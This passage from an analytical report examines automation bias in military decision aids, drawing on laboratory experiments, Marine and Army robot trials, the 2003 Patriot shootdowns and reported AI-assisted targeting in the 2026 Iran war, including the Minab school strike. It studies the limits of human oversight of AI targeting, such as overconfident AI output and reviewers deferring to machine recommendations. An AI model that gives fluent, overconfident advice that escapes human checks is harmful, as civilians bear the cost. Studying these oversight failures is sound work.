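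The stakes are also low in simulators, and people may take more care when a mistake could kill someone. Experiments that raised the penalty for errors have had mixed results on whether people then check more.

Real danger also makes checking riskier. An air defence crew that pauses to check a warning loses nothing if the alarm is false, but may die if the missile is real. Higher stakes could therefore make a crew either more careful or quicker to accept the machine's warning, depending on which mistake it fears more, and a bonus payment can't reproduce that conflict.

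### Why do rare errors matter?

If each decision takes 11 seconds, as in the vehicle task, a machine that is 75 percent reliable gives the operator a wrong recommendation about every 44 seconds. At 99.9 percent reliability, the operator gets one about every three hours.

This changes how a sensible operator should behave. The table uses the formula for the optimal response bias and a sensitivity (d′) of 2.18, the average with the fuller display in the vehicle task. It assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that the operator always uses that bias.

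| Machine's reliability | Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Best c | Share of wrong advice rejected | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | −0.50 | 72% | 70 |
| 95% | 50 | −1.35 | 40% | 30 |
| 99% | 10 | −2.11 | 15% | 8 or 9 |
| 99.9% | 1 | −3.17 | 2% | 1 |

The operator is equally skilled in every row. With the most reliable machine, a recommendation that looks wrong is much more likely to be a good one the operator has misjudged, so the operator should accept almost every recommendation.

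The answer changes if accepting an error does far more harm. If it were 1,000 times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the same operator should reject about 86 percent of wrong advice. But with one error in every 1,000 recommendations, the operator would also overrule about 138 good ones, which few commanders would tolerate for long.

Experiments suggest that people are more likely to miss events that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

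*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports much the same result for trained radiologists doing their real job. The researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists read only those 100 cases, so that half had cancer, they missed 12 percent.

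Neither experiment included an automated adviser. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) studied automation that failed only once in 30 minutes. In the more complex versions of the task, fewer people caught the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

The students in the vehicle task, who caught about 73 percent of errors, would probably catch fewer with a very reliable machine.

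To measure this in a laboratory where each person met one error in 1,000 missions, researchers would need about 340 people in each group, each working for about three hours. That would give them an 80 percent chance of telling a catch rate of 73 percent from one of 63 percent. The hospital method looks more practical. Researchers could slip a few known errors into months of routine training.

However, errors in real systems aren't always rare. Maven, the Pentagon's main AI program for finding and ranking targets, correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. An experimental Air Force targeting program in 2021 was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence.

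These figures come from older object-recognition software, so they don't give the error rate of today's target recommendations. They do show that a laboratory aid with 75 percent reliability isn't unrealistically poor. A system that is nearly perfect on most days and poor on a few is harder for operators, because they may form their opinion of it on the good days.

### Are scripted aids too simple?

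The program in the vehicle task follows a script. It makes one proposal, can't answer questions, and doesn't change between sessions. Newer AI systems can generate fluent arguments for a wrong answer, and an update may change which mistakes they make.

Both differences could make oversight harder. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that operators may defer too much to a well-written recommendation with exact coordinates and a ranked list of targets. They also note that a January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires adopting leading AI models within 30 days of their release. Operators who have learned one model's weak points may have to learn a new set with the next model.

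There is little direct evidence so far. In the Air Force laboratory's experiment on intelligence analysis, people did much worse when a language model's advice was wrong, even though researchers had warned them about its mistakes. This agrees with the results for simpler aids. Researchers could test whether a persuasive explanation itself does harm by giving two groups the same wrong answer, one with the explanation and one without.

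*This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), a master's thesis by a Marine Corps officer, describes an experiment by Gutzwiller and Reeder on machines that learn from their users. People trained a program to plan searches. Participants then compared plans from human-trained programs with plans from programs that had developed without human help. They chose the human-trained plans more often but trusted them less. They may have trusted them less because somebody else had trained the programs. With learning machines too, people can therefore rely more on a program they trust less.

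### What happened in tests with real vehicles?

Yurkovich tested whether Marines would trust a robot more if they had trained it themselves. In February 2020, 40 infantry Marines at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina played a video game that simulated a small ground robot in and around buildings. One group believed they were teaching the robot how to behave, and the other believed they were learning what it could do. Both groups then watched video from a real robot as it searched a courtyard and a building, while counting coloured blocks on another screen as a stand-in for a squad leader's other work.

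| | Believed they had trained the robot | Believed experts had programmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode over remote control | 12 of 19 | 9 of 21 |
| Time spent on the game | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Looks at the robot's video | 37 | 37 |

Only the difference in time spent on the game was statistically significant. Yurkovich had planned for 50 participants but got fewer because of snow and the Marines' training schedule, so the experiment could easily have missed a real preference among the Marines for the robot they had "trained".

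A hidden operator drove the supposedly autonomous robot, the game recorded nothing about how the Marines played, and the researchers pretended that the remote control was broken so that everyone would use the "autonomous" mode. They explained the deception afterwards. An official U.S. Marines article, *NPS Researchers, Marines Explore the Trust Factor in Human-Machine Teaming* (2020), nevertheless calls the machine "an autonomous robot".

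Deceiving the Marines about the robot was a reasonable way to study trust, since their beliefs about it mattered more than its software. But the researchers had no comparison group that skipped the game, so they couldn't tell whether trust built in a simulator carries over to a real vehicle. They also didn't plant mistakes for the Marines to catch, so the experiment showed little about oversight. It did show that serving infantry will take part in a realistic test of this kind.

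*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Army trial with real weapons at Fort Carson, Colorado. Twelve soldiers trained in simulators and then on the vehicles themselves. Eight formed four crews, each with an operator and a gunner for an armed robotic vehicle. The other four operated two crewed vehicles that worked with the robots.

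Each robotic vehicle crew completed seven live-fire engagements and needed 70 out of 100 points to qualify in each. Three crews together qualified in 20 of their 21 engagements. The fourth, which had the least experience, qualified in three of seven because it was slow to find and hit targets.

The crews did many tasks by hand, so those scores are not clear evidence that they worked well with the autonomy. The robotic vehicle operators rated their vehicle an average of 1.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness and 1.4 for autonomous capability. Gunners rated it 3.5 and 2.0. The systems were at an early stage and had technical faults, and safety rules limited how fast the vehicles could drive themselves. The soldiers' caution may therefore have been well calibrated.

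Some of the distrust may have come from crewmates. The gunners rated the self-driving poorly even though they never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators had influenced them. A laboratory experiment with one person at a screen can't detect such influence.

The trial can't test the laboratory findings on misuse because it had four crews, no planted errors and no comparison with ordinary vehicles. It is better evidence that trained soldiers may not use automation they find slow or faulty, and that a good mission score can hide this.

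### What did the Patriot inquiries find?

Researchers can also check laboratory findings against real accidents, although they can't rerun an accident with one factor changed. Patriot missiles shot down two aircraft in the Iraq war in 2003, a Tornado on March 23, killing two people, and an F/A-18 on April 2, killing one.

The UK Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The inquiry found several contributing causes:

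- the computer's rules for recognising such missiles were very broad;
- the battery received no identification signal from the aircraft, probably because of a power fault on board;
- the battery had no communications link to its headquarters, which might have corrected the picture;
- the crew had trained on general threats, not on the threats in Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues give 15 seconds, but even a minute is short for a crew that believed it was under attack.

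In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. The board recommended more operator involvement and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights over an area with 60 Patriot units, creating so many possible encounters (millions) that even a very unlikely failure could happen.

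These findings agree with the laboratory results in several ways. The machine's error was rare, the crew had little time, and their training had not prepared them for false alarms. But the inquiries can't show that automation bias caused the deaths. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had no identification signal, no outside help and good reason to fear for their lives. A crew with the same information and a less automated system might also have fired.

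### What is known about AI-assisted targeting in 2026?

The US military used AI on a large scale to help choose targets in its 2026 war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had confirmed it was using AI tools. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer. The main software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and ranks possible targets.

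A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Officers may have had longer than that to review each one, because many people may have worked in parallel and started before the war. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officers "supposedly review every target", but the military hasn't published how long they take or how many recommendations they reject.

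Most of the debate about this review concerns one attack. On February 28, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. By late September, the US military had not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

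In May, Cooper said the Pentagon's investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released it by late October, so most of what is known about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials.

The best-supported explanation is outdated data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show workers had added separate entrances to the site by early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Military records reportedly still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.

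Accounts of what people did with this data differ:

- **Staff trusted the AI too much.** Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the school among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff had too much confidence in such recommendations, as EconoTimes reports.
- **Commanders bypassed warnings.** Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders set aside warnings about out-of-date intelligence for "expediency". The warnings appeared in the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
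- **People, and not AI, were at fault.** This is what sources told Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
- **Too few specialists were left to check.** ProPublica reports that Central Command's ten-person team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk to one, with a handful of positions refilled for the war. Bloomberg's sources said that such specialists didn't assess the school before the strike.

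Sources also disagree about the AI's role. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

If staff did trust Maven too much, the case would closely match the laboratory findings. People check a machine's output less when the machine is usually right and time is short, and if they look only at that output, they can't see facts the machine lacks. Participants in the vehicle task could find the missing storm on the map, but a reviewer at Central Command might have had to look outside the targeting system to discover the school.

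The account of the bypassed warnings describes deliberate risk-taking, in which a commander knows that the data may be old but goes ahead to save time. This differs from automation bias, in which an officer accepts a target because the software seems reliable. Both could have happened. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

The strike might have happened even without AI, because a human planner using the same database would have found the same wrong label. To show that Maven contributed, investigators would need evidence that without it, the school would have been left off the list or reviewers would have checked it more carefully. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that doesn't show how much the recommendation influenced that person.

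Other field evidence has the same limit. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia increased when the military introduced AI targeting, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions. By then, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World, the software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. It still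 can't correct the military's official databases.

The new flags address missing information and may help a reviewer who has time to read them. They are less likely to help if commanders can disregard them as easily as they reportedly disregarded the earlier warnings. Central Command could test this by planting outdated target records at a low rate in realistic exercises, under wartime pressure, and counting how many of those targets its staff approve.
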